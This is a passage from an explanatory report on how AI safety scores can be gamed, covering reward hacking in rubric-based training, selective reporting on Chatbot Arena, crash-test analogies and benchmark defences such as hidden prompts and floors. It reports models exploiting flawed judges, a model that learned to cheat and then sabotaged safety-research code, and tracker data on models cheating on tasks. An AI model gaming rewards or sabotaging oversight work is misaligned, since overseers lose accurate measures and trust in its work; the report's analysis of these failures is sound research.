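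The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Replacing the reward model with Skywork and changing nothing else reduced the share to 6.8%. With 256 candidates, only 1.6% of choices were unsafe because no safe reply had passed the classifier. In nearly all other cases of safety hacking, a safe reply was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward.

The Safe RLHF reward model probably did worse because its training data ranked helpfulness separately from harm. For a harmful request, the reply it scores as most helpful may well be the most dangerous. The second criterion therefore matters even when safety is a strict requirement, because it determines which of the classifier's mistakes reach the user.

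The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, caps extreme rewards and chooses among the accepted replies at random, with better odds for higher rewards. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted replies and p is the chance of returning one of them, then

|p − κ| ≤ √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

Here C measures how strongly the procedure favours some accepted replies over others. It is 1 for a random choice from all accepted replies and 2 for a random choice from the top-scoring half. The remedy limits C, so the bound does not grow with N, but the bound can be loose. With κ = 9.1% and C = 2, it allows p to reach 38%, although choosing from the top half could at most double the rate, to 18%.

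The remedy reduced safety hacking with the Safe RLHF reward model but not with Skywork. With Skywork, it returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for choosing the reply with the highest reward. The remedy limits the damage from a bad ranking but loses some of the benefit of a good one. It also cannot remove unsafe replies that the classifier has accepted.

### Rubric scores and independent judgements

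Rubrics break quality into requirements that people can read and check, which should make them harder to exploit than a single learned reward. Three experiments from 2026 compared rubric scores with judgements not used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the replies against the same rubrics.

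As training went on, more and more of the credit the weaker judge newly gave was false, even though its initial agreement with the panel seemed high enough for training. It had agreed with the panel on 83% of requirements in the untrained model's medical replies. At first, the whole panel rejected 39% of the requirements the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. In science, that share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

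In about a third of the false credits, the judge accepted a reply that met only one part of a two-part requirement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general effect as strong optimisation turning small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus biases and random error. Training can raise the score through the biases, for example by making replies longer when the judge favours length.

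A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with that judge, panel members preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics is the cause. Requirements to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, while requirements to avoid something or get a fact right carried only 8.6%. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but much harder to list every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion requirements the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the avoidance and accuracy requirements fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The team's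 explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the rubrics, and they trained only one model for each setup.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the timing more closely. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's replies to questions from a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

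The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single requirement always earns credit. Dropping about half of the requirements raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical model's best score during training barely changed, so stopping at step 240 would have worked about as well. However, the developer has to keep paying for the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much, to know when to stop.

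Duplicate requirements weaken this remedy. If a rubric states one requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar requirements together, which further improved the results for every model size and subject.

### Changing the weights or the formula

Adjusting the weights did not fix the problem in either experiment that tried it. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to requirements on which the model's replies differ most. Late in training, the medical score from the stronger judge averaged 27.0% with this method and 28.2% with the ordinary rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method gives extra weight to the requirements that the model is learning to exploit.

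*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also tried new weights, and then changed how the requirements combine. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. A language model scored the replies on two measures. The first, coverage, is based on HealthBench's specific requirements for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. The second is based on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

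| Training | Coverage | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of requirements | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same requirements in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same requirements, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

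With the weighted sum, the model gained about five points of coverage and lost more than half of its score on the physicians' criteria. Its replies became about four times as long. In one reply, the advice to call the emergency number came after more than 2,000 characters. Shorter replies hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's replies. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower it. A reply could therefore omit its main recommendation, mention an extra item and still receive a higher reward.

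All-or-nothing groups give credit only if the reply meets every requirement in the group. Suppose two requirements each have weight w, and the model gives the right emergency advice 20% of the time and reminds the patient to drink water 50% of the time. Under a weighted sum, raising either rate by 30 percentage points adds 0.3w to the expected reward. If the two requirements are instead grouped, with a total weight of 2w, and the model meets them independently, the same increase adds 0.3w for the emergency advice but only 0.12w for the reminder, because the reminder earns nothing when the emergency advice is wrong, which is 80% of the time.

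With the wording of the requirements unchanged, grouping them recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single overall mark recovered slightly more. The researchers' own method also adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, for example if the reply delays urgent care. All three versions still did far worse than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. The group scores are still added together, so the model can raise its total by writing longer replies that cover more groups.

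Stricter rules can also leave the algorithm with too little to learn from, because it works by comparing several replies to the same prompt and reinforcing the better ones. When the researchers merged all the requirements into one group, the replies received identical rewards in about two thirds of these comparisons, which therefore provided no training signal. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training starts, and a developer could combine this method with either dropout or grouping.

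### Whether gains on one criterion carry over

The strongest evidence of substitution comes from medicine, where both Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that rubric scores rose while independent judgements fell. But the second paper ran the same kind of training in four subjects, and the results varied. The last two columns of the table show how often two judge models, without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's reply.

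| Subject | Change on criteria not used in training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing is a clear case of joint improvement, since the criteria left out of training improved and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The paper doesn't establish why, but it suggests that writing models may work added material into the text instead of tacking it on. In medicine, naming an item without explaining it earned about a third as much reward as adding real content, while in writing it earned no detectable reward. In science, one independent judge nearly always preferred the trained model and the other nearly always preferred the untrained one, so we can't say with confidence whether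 the answers improved.

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, training improved true quality for the first few hundred steps and damaged it later. At the end of the medical run, the model trained without dropout passed 31.3% of the requirements on adapting to the patient's context, compared with 44.0% for the model trained with half of the requirements dropped. On communication, the two were almost equal, at 35.4% and 35.9%. The damage was therefore greatest on the requirements that take more understanding, as it was on the hard criterion in the effort example.

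The training method can change the result even when the examples come from the same rubric collection. When Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate the collection's sample medical answers, its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and its coverage score also rose. But its score on MedQA, a medical exam with no rubric, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. A composite of only the first two scores would have shown only improvement.

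Dai and colleagues found that harmlessness and helpfulness rose together, and OpenAI's experiment with safe completions also improved safety on ambiguous requests while making replies more helpful. Both results support the view that the two qualities can improve together, but the training measured both directly. The results therefore provide little evidence about a safety quality that has no criterion of its own.

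In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. The experiment shows that training on one criterion can make behaviour worse on another, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because Anthropic had made cheating unusually easy to discover. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. A composite score built from chat prompts would probably have missed that misbehaviour.

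## How developers respond to a published score

A training algorithm can change only the model, but a company trying to improve its published score can also choose which version to submit, which results to report and what software to put in front of the model. Car makers have worked under published safety ratings for decades, and outsiders can buy the cars and crash-test them to check how the makers responded.

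### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that car insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. The impact bypasses most of the car's main front structure, and at first most models earned marginal or poor ratings. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers responded by making structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating.

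IIHS next ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure was pushed as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and a door came open. On the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

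When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. The other three cars had similar structural results on both sides.

The mounts for the pedals and steering wheel brace the driver's side of a car, so these results alone don't prove that the makers were responding to the test. A second comparison makes that much more likely. IIHS also has an older test that uses 40% of the car's front, and other organisations run a similar test on the opposite side in countries where people drive on the left. When IIHS tried this older test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both did well enough for a good rating. Of these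 two types of passenger-side crash, the RAV4 therefore failed only in the one that nobody had been testing.

No maker had cheated, and the driver-side improvements were real. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said that IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was sensible because every car has a driver and many trips have no passenger. But the passenger side had zero weight in the rating, and several makers gave it little or no effort, as the multitask models predict. The tests show this neglect, but they don't show whether passenger protection got worse, because IIHS did not compare it before and after the redesigns.

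IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) announced a separate passenger-side rating and required a good or acceptable result for the institute's top award for 2018. Of the first 13 midsize cars rated, ten were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal. None was rated marginal or poor for structure, and the main remaining problem was airbags that failed to catch the passenger's head. FenderBender (April 2018), a trade magazine for collision repairers, reported good ratings for five of seven small SUVs, up from one of seven two years earlier.

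The two groups of SUVs were not the same, so the comparison is rough. IIHS also let makers submit their own test data, subject to occasional audits, for models they expected to do well, so the published ratings probably lean towards cars that pass. Still, soon after IIHS began to measure what makers had neglected, they seem to have fixed much of it.

A rating can also remain useful after it stops distinguishing between products. When IIHS introduced its original side-impact test in 2003, about one in five models earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that all 20 small SUVs it examined had earned a good rating on the original test, but their results on a harder version varied widely. The institute credits the original test with saving lives, citing ten years of crash data in which drivers of cars with a good side rating fared much better. AI safety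 composites still lack this kind of predictive evidence.

### Four routes to a higher score

An AI developer has more ways to respond to a published score than a car maker does, because a model can learn the test itself. The table lists four responses, who benefits from each, and the evidence that would reveal it.

| Route | Who is safer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Anyone the model could harm | Similar gains on tests by other authors, and fewer harmful replies in use |
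| Training on similar prompts | People exposed to requests like those in the test | A large gain on the test and much smaller gains on other tests of the same quality |
| Choosing which versions or benchmarks to report | Nobody, unless the chosen version really is safer | Lower scores on a retest, or a full list of results that is worse than the published selection |
| Adding a filter at the tested endpoint | People protected by that endpoint's filter | A lower score for the same model without the filter |

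Developers can combine these routes, and the boundary between the first two is blurred. A model trained on many varied requests for help with fraud may learn to recognise fraud in general, while one trained on a few hundred requests with the same wording probably learns the wording. New prompts by the same authors would not distinguish these cases very well, because they share the authors' habits. A test in another format, such as a long conversation or a task with software tools, would work better.

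Paired harmless requests, like those Scale Labs uses in FORTRESS, also help detect proxy substitution. If a developer has only made its model more likely to refuse requests containing certain words, over-refusal rises as the risk score falls.

Selective reporting can raise a score even when no version is safer than any other. Suppose a developer makes 27 versions of a model, each with a true refusal rate of 70%, and tests each on 400 prompts. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 74.6% on average, 4.6 points higher by luck alone. Testing the versions on the same prompts would correlate their errors and make the gain smaller. Selecting which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. If a new model is no safer than the old one, and the developer compares them on ten benchmarks with fresh samples of 400 prompts, the three most favourable results will show an average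 gain of about 3.5 points.

Filters are the hardest route to judge from the outside. A filter that blocks dangerous replies is a legitimate safeguard because it protects the public from people who use that service. But the score becomes misleading when a reader applies it to a different system, such as DeepSeek R1 without its filter. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) also reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that retraining, merging or compressing an open-weight model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. A company that downloads an altered copy of a well-rated model may therefore get a less safe one, even if the developer reported everything honestly.

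### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, which is a preference leaderboard and not a safety score. A visitor types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

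where each π is a model's strength. Ratings appear on a scale like the one chess players use, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that providers could test several unreleased versions under false names and then publish a score only for the one they released. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had submitted models to the site.

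Singh and colleagues simulated how much a provider gains by keeping only the highest of several scores, but the paper gives two different figures, roughly 100 points from testing 10 versions and roughly 50 points from testing 20. They also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

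Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical models overlapped. Arena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

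Arena has the better case on the size of the luck effect. Eleven points is about what we would expect from picking the luckiest of 50 identical models if each score had a standard error of five points. The scores of the two identical Cohere models had standard errors of about 11 points, so a 17-point difference between them is unremarkable. With errors that large, picking the best of 50 would gain about 25 points. The advantage therefore depends mainly on how many votes each version has received, and it shrinks if the site collects more. The 38-point difference between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so it may reflect a real difference in how much people liked them.

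Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this second kind of gain is legitimate because helping a provider find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is reasonable for a leaderboard meant to measure preference, but in a safety composite, the version that truly scores highest may lead partly because of quirks in the test. Suppose half of the variation in score between versions comes from safety and half from unrelated habits that the test happens to reward. Then, on average, only half of the gain from choosing the top scorer is a gain in safety. Testing on new prompts of the same kind would remove any gain from luck, but not the gain from those habits.

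In its first reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a provider releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that this misses the point, since providers can test dozens of versions and keep the losing scores private. Readers then cannot see how many attempts a score took. Arena has said it plans to mark a score as "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the provider tested more than ten versions in parallel.

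The released model may also differ from the tested one. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, although users who tried it were unimpressed. A likely reason is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users. If a developer did this with a safety test, the published score would be for a model that the public could not use.

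Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer trains on messages from the leaderboard. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena contests. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. To check whether the gains carried over, they used MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

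| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled and the MMLU result fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an automated judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't directly measure leaderboard performance. The MMLU comparison is also weaker evidence against the model's improvement than it appears, because a model can learn to write much better replies without learning more facts. A test of ordinary conversation from another source would have shown more clearly whether the model had improved or merely adapted to the site's users.

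Even so, the experiment shows how much a modest change in training data can move a test result. It also weakens the common assumption that tests with constantly changing prompts are safe from this kind of training. Of the messages Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January 2025.

### NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench

Singh and colleagues treat training for the test as a problem, but some safety tools now encourage developers to train against the weaknesses a test reveals. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a suite that combines risk definitions, evaluations and "targeted post-training", or further training aimed at particular weaknesses. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *助力 AI 管控* that companies would evaluate a model, train it to correct the problems they find, and evaluate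 it again to confirm that it has become safer.

The risk definitions come from the same taxonomy as those in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. The taxonomy has 30 risk types in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. NVIDIA recommends the index to teams that want to check whether stronger safeguards have left useful behaviour intact. A developer who follows this advice uses a public score as feedback during development, which creates the pressure that leads to proxy substitution.

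Published scores do have benefits, though. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may have no provider to supply safeguards. If a test shows that the model readily writes phishing messages, the developer should fix that. Refusing to train on known weaknesses to preserve the test as a clean measurement would leave users exposed. A shared list of risks also lets companies compare results and notice what they have left out.

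The second evaluation loses more independence if it shares prompt writers or a judge model with the training than if it shares only a list of risk types. When only the list is shared, a developer still has to improve on prompts that it has not seen. When writers or a judge are shared too, the developer can gain by adapting to those writers' habits or that judge's mistakes, as the models trained on medical rubrics did. The organisations in this case overlap a good deal. Scale AI contributes to Model Risk Bench and also wrote FORTRESS, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index. NVIDIA helps to define the risks, supplies the training tools and makes models that these indexes rank. Such overlap need not produce a favourable result. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an NVIDIA model comes last on prompt injection in the tracker from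 Gray Swan, which has developed benchmarks with NVIDIA.

Neither report of the launch gives before-and-after results for a model. Useful results would separate the risks a developer trained on from the others. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 of the 30 risk types, and its refusal rate rises from 60% to 90% on those but only from 60% to 66% on the other ten. An index covering only the 20 trained types would show a gain of 30 points, while the average over all 30 types would rise by 22. The six-point gain on the untrained types is the best evidence of how the model might respond to a risk that nobody listed. Over-refusal and resistance to longer attacks would need the same comparison.

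### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gives companies a different incentive, because its index grades their conduct as well as their models. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could choose how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

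Each domain therefore has a stated weight of one sixth, whether it contains four indicators or ten. The table's last column shows each domain's estimated actual influence, calculated by applying the variance formula for effective weights to the published letter grades.

| Domain | Indicators | Highest and lowest grade | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B to F | 20% |
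| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ to F | 19% |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ to D− | 19% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− to F | 18% |
| Current harms | 9 | B− to F | 15% |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ to F | 11% |

(The percentages add up to more than 100 because of rounding.) Influence is spread much more evenly than in HELM Safety. Existential safety, which concerns the control of AI systems at or above human ability, has the least influence because six of the nine companies received an F.

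The overall grade includes safety benchmarks through four of the nine indicators in the current harms domain: HELM Safety, HELM AIR, the Center for AI Safety's tests and TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness. If the experts weighted all nine equally, these four would make up about 7% of the overall grade. Mistral, in last place with 0.33 on a scale where an A is 4.0, could then gain at most 0.30 by going from an F to an A on every benchmark. That would move it past DeepSeek (0.47) but not xAI (0.65).

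A company could gain slightly more from voluntary cooperation. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing record whether a company reported to the G7's voluntary scheme, signed the EU's Code of Practice, adhered to the safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, answered the institute's own survey, and endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. If the indicators in the domain were weighted equally, these five would make up about 8% of the overall grade. A company could meet most of them without changing a model, although some of the documents commit it to changing how it works.

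Disclosure also affects the other domains, because most of the evidence consists of documents the companies published. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This doesn't show that answering raised their grades, because safer companies may be more willing to answer. But the survey indicator alone could account for the gap between Z.ai, the lowest of the five at 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer and scored 0.87.

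Mistral did not answer the survey either, so the experts judged it on public evidence, including what the institute calls weak results on safety benchmarks. A company that doesn't respond may have internal safeguards that earn it no credit, or it may have none. The grade does not show which is true, so it is better evidence of what outsiders can confirm than of what happens inside the company.

The index rewards more than paperwork. Its risk assessment domain counts tests that companies have carried out, not promises. The institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. Disclosure also has some value of its own, since publishing safety tests lets others find faults in them.

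Changes in rank also do not show that the index changed developers' behaviour. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and has published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, which would explain the new documents even if the index had no effect.

### Evidence about safety composites

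There is almost no direct evidence that an AI developer has gamed a composite safety score, in the sense of raising it in a way the developer knew would not make people safer. The crash tests concern cars, Chatbot Arena measures preference, and DeepSeek published its benchmark results both with and without its filter.

One possible reason is that developers have had little to gain so far. HELM Safety dates from 2024 and the Artificial Analysis index only from December 2026, and nobody has shown that either affects sales the way a crash rating can. Preference leaderboards attracted far more commercial attention, and developers did extensive private testing on them. If buyers or regulators begin to choose models by a safety composite, the incentives will probably become more like those for preference leaderboards.

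The lack of evidence is also less reassuring for AI models than it would be for cars. IIHS could buy a RAV4 and crash-test its other side. To learn how a proprietary model got its safety score, an outsider would need its training data, the scores of its unreleased versions and access to the model without its filters, all of which the developer controls. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can at least run the model without filters and test whether a gain on public prompts persists when the prompts are reformatted.

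## How composite scores are protected

The builder of a composite score controls the formula, the prompts and the conditions under which a result counts. It can use each of these to make some kinds of proxy substitution harder, even though it cannot see how a developer trained its model.

### Recalculating the ranking under other weights

A builder can publish the range of rankings that plausible weights would produce, instead of a single ranking. The OECD and European Commission's handbook on composite indicators (2008) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis as a routine step. The builder sets a range for each weight, recalculates the composite at many points within those ranges and reports how often each model takes each place.

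For example, suppose a builder uses the FORTRESS results to compute a weighted average of refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones. The builder thinks any weight from 50% to 90% is reasonable for refusal.

| Weight on refusal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51.2% | Claude 4 Sonnet | o3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 51.2% to 75.7% | o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
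| 75.7% to 82.0% | o3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| 82.0% to 90% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |

If every weight in the range is equally plausible, o3 comes first 77% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20% and Claude 4 Sonnet 3%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 always rank fourth, fifth and sixth. A buyer can therefore rely on the same three models leading under any weights in the range, but not on their order.

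Testing a range of weights protects readers from a builder who picks the weights that favour one model. It takes almost no extra work, since the builder already has the results. But somebody still has to choose the range. If the builder had stopped the range at 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would never have come first and o3 would have led 96% of the time.

Recalculation also does little to change what developers work on. Even if a builder draws the weights at random after developers submit their models, a model's average score over all the draws equals its score at the average weights, because a weighted sum is linear in its weights. A developer that wants the highest average score will therefore divide its effort as if the builder had announced those average weights. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a model trained on the prompts of every benchmark in the composite may come first under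 any weights.

### Floors

A floor stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous weakness with strength elsewhere. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published such a floor, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the standard sets out attacks a leading model should withstand and is based entirely on defences that other developers already use. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them.

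FAR.AI treats a pass as weak evidence that a model is secure, because the model may still fall to an attack outside the standard. It treats a fail as strong evidence that a model is insecure, because the model lacks protection that its competitors have shown to be practical. Since the standard only requires such protection, it is hard to dismiss as unreasonable, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. But the standard leaves out any attack that no developer has a defence against, however dangerous it is. FAR.AI plans to make the standard stricter as attacks and defences change.

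A floor is only as reliable as the test used to enforce it. Wachi and colleagues found that unsafe replies passed the classifier meant to exclude them. If the list of attacks used in a test is published, a developer can also block those attacks by recognizing their wording, although testing the attacks in combination makes this harder.

Measurement error also makes floors unreliable. Suppose a composite has five floors at 90%, each with its own test of 400 prompts. A model whose true result is 92% on all five still has about a 28% chance of missing at least one floor. A model whose true result is 88% on a single criterion has about a 12% chance of passing, but if its developer can try ten times with new prompts, the chance of at least one pass is 73%. A builder who uses floors should therefore limit the number of official attempts and publish all of them.

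### Separate results

If a builder publishes no total score, a strong result cannot hide a weak one. Gray Swan takes this approach in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks are new tests that Gray Swan introduced with NVIDIA.

The best models differ from one hazard to another. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on assigned tasks, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Gemini 4 Argon therefore ranked eighth or lower on cheating, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked third or lower on prompt injection.

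The two lists look more alike at the bottom. Open-weight models from NVIDIA and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, and Fakti.bg reports prompt-injection rates of 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An average of the two hazards would identify the weak models reasonably well, but it would be much less useful to a company choosing among the strong ones, because the right choice depends on whether the model will, for example, read email from strangers, where it needs to resist prompt injection, or write code unattended, where it needs to avoid cheating.

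Publishing results separately lets readers choose the weights instead of the builder, but it also gives developers more results to choose from in their advertising. Suppose 20 models are equally safe and luck alone decides which one leads on each of 17 independent benchmarks. Each model then has a 58% chance of leading on at least one, and if it does, its developer can truthfully call it the safest in the field on that measure. Separate publication also does not stop a developer from training for a particular benchmark.

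### Hidden prompts at AILuminate

Hidden prompts are the usual defence against training on the test. MLCommons uses them in AILuminate, which grades chat systems on 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says hidden prompts help prevent developers from overfitting their systems to the test. Its *Technical Users* describes more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public and half hidden. A cloud service sends the prompts to a system one at a time, and a group of evaluator models judges the replies. Developers can choose from four versions of the test.

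| Version | Prompts | Evaluator | Can a developer publish the result under the MLCommons name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | Private | Yes |

MLCommons gives each system an overall grade and one for each hazard. For most grades, it compares the system with a reference made from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below shows what the scale would mean if the reference gave violating replies 4% of the time, a figure invented for illustration.

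| Grade | Violating replies relative to the reference | With a reference at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 12% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 6% to 12% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 2% to 6% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | Under 2% |
| Excellent | Meets a fixed ideal goal | Does not depend on the reference |

MLCommons says that "Good" means a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. A relative scale can keep up with progress, but a system's grade can then change even if the system doesn't. If better small models brought the reference down to 2%, a system with 3.5% violating replies would drop from Good to Fair. Because MLCommons builds the reference from the two best performers, releasing a bad model can't make the standard easier to meet, as it could with min-max scaling.

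Comparing a system's results on the public and secret prompts can reveal memorisation. With 12,000 prompts in each set, a system that gives violating replies to 1% of the public prompts and 2% of the secret ones shows a gap of more than six standard errors. Scale AI uses the same method with fewer prompts for FORTRESS. Scale Labs says that the public dataset contains only 500 of the benchmark's more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, and that it keeps a private set to guard against contamination. With about 500 prompts in each set and scores near 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of five points, so FORTRESS can reveal only fairly heavy memorisation.

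Hidden prompts protect a score much less when a developer learns the style of the test. MLCommons expects its offline practice test to give broadly the same results as the official one, and offers it for "iterative in-house alignment" to the benchmark. It tells developers they can keep practising until a model is ready to submit. This is a reasonable way to spread good safety practice, but a developer who has tuned a model on 12,000 practice prompts will probably do well on 12,000 secret ones of the same kind, whether or not the model has become safer with other kinds of request.

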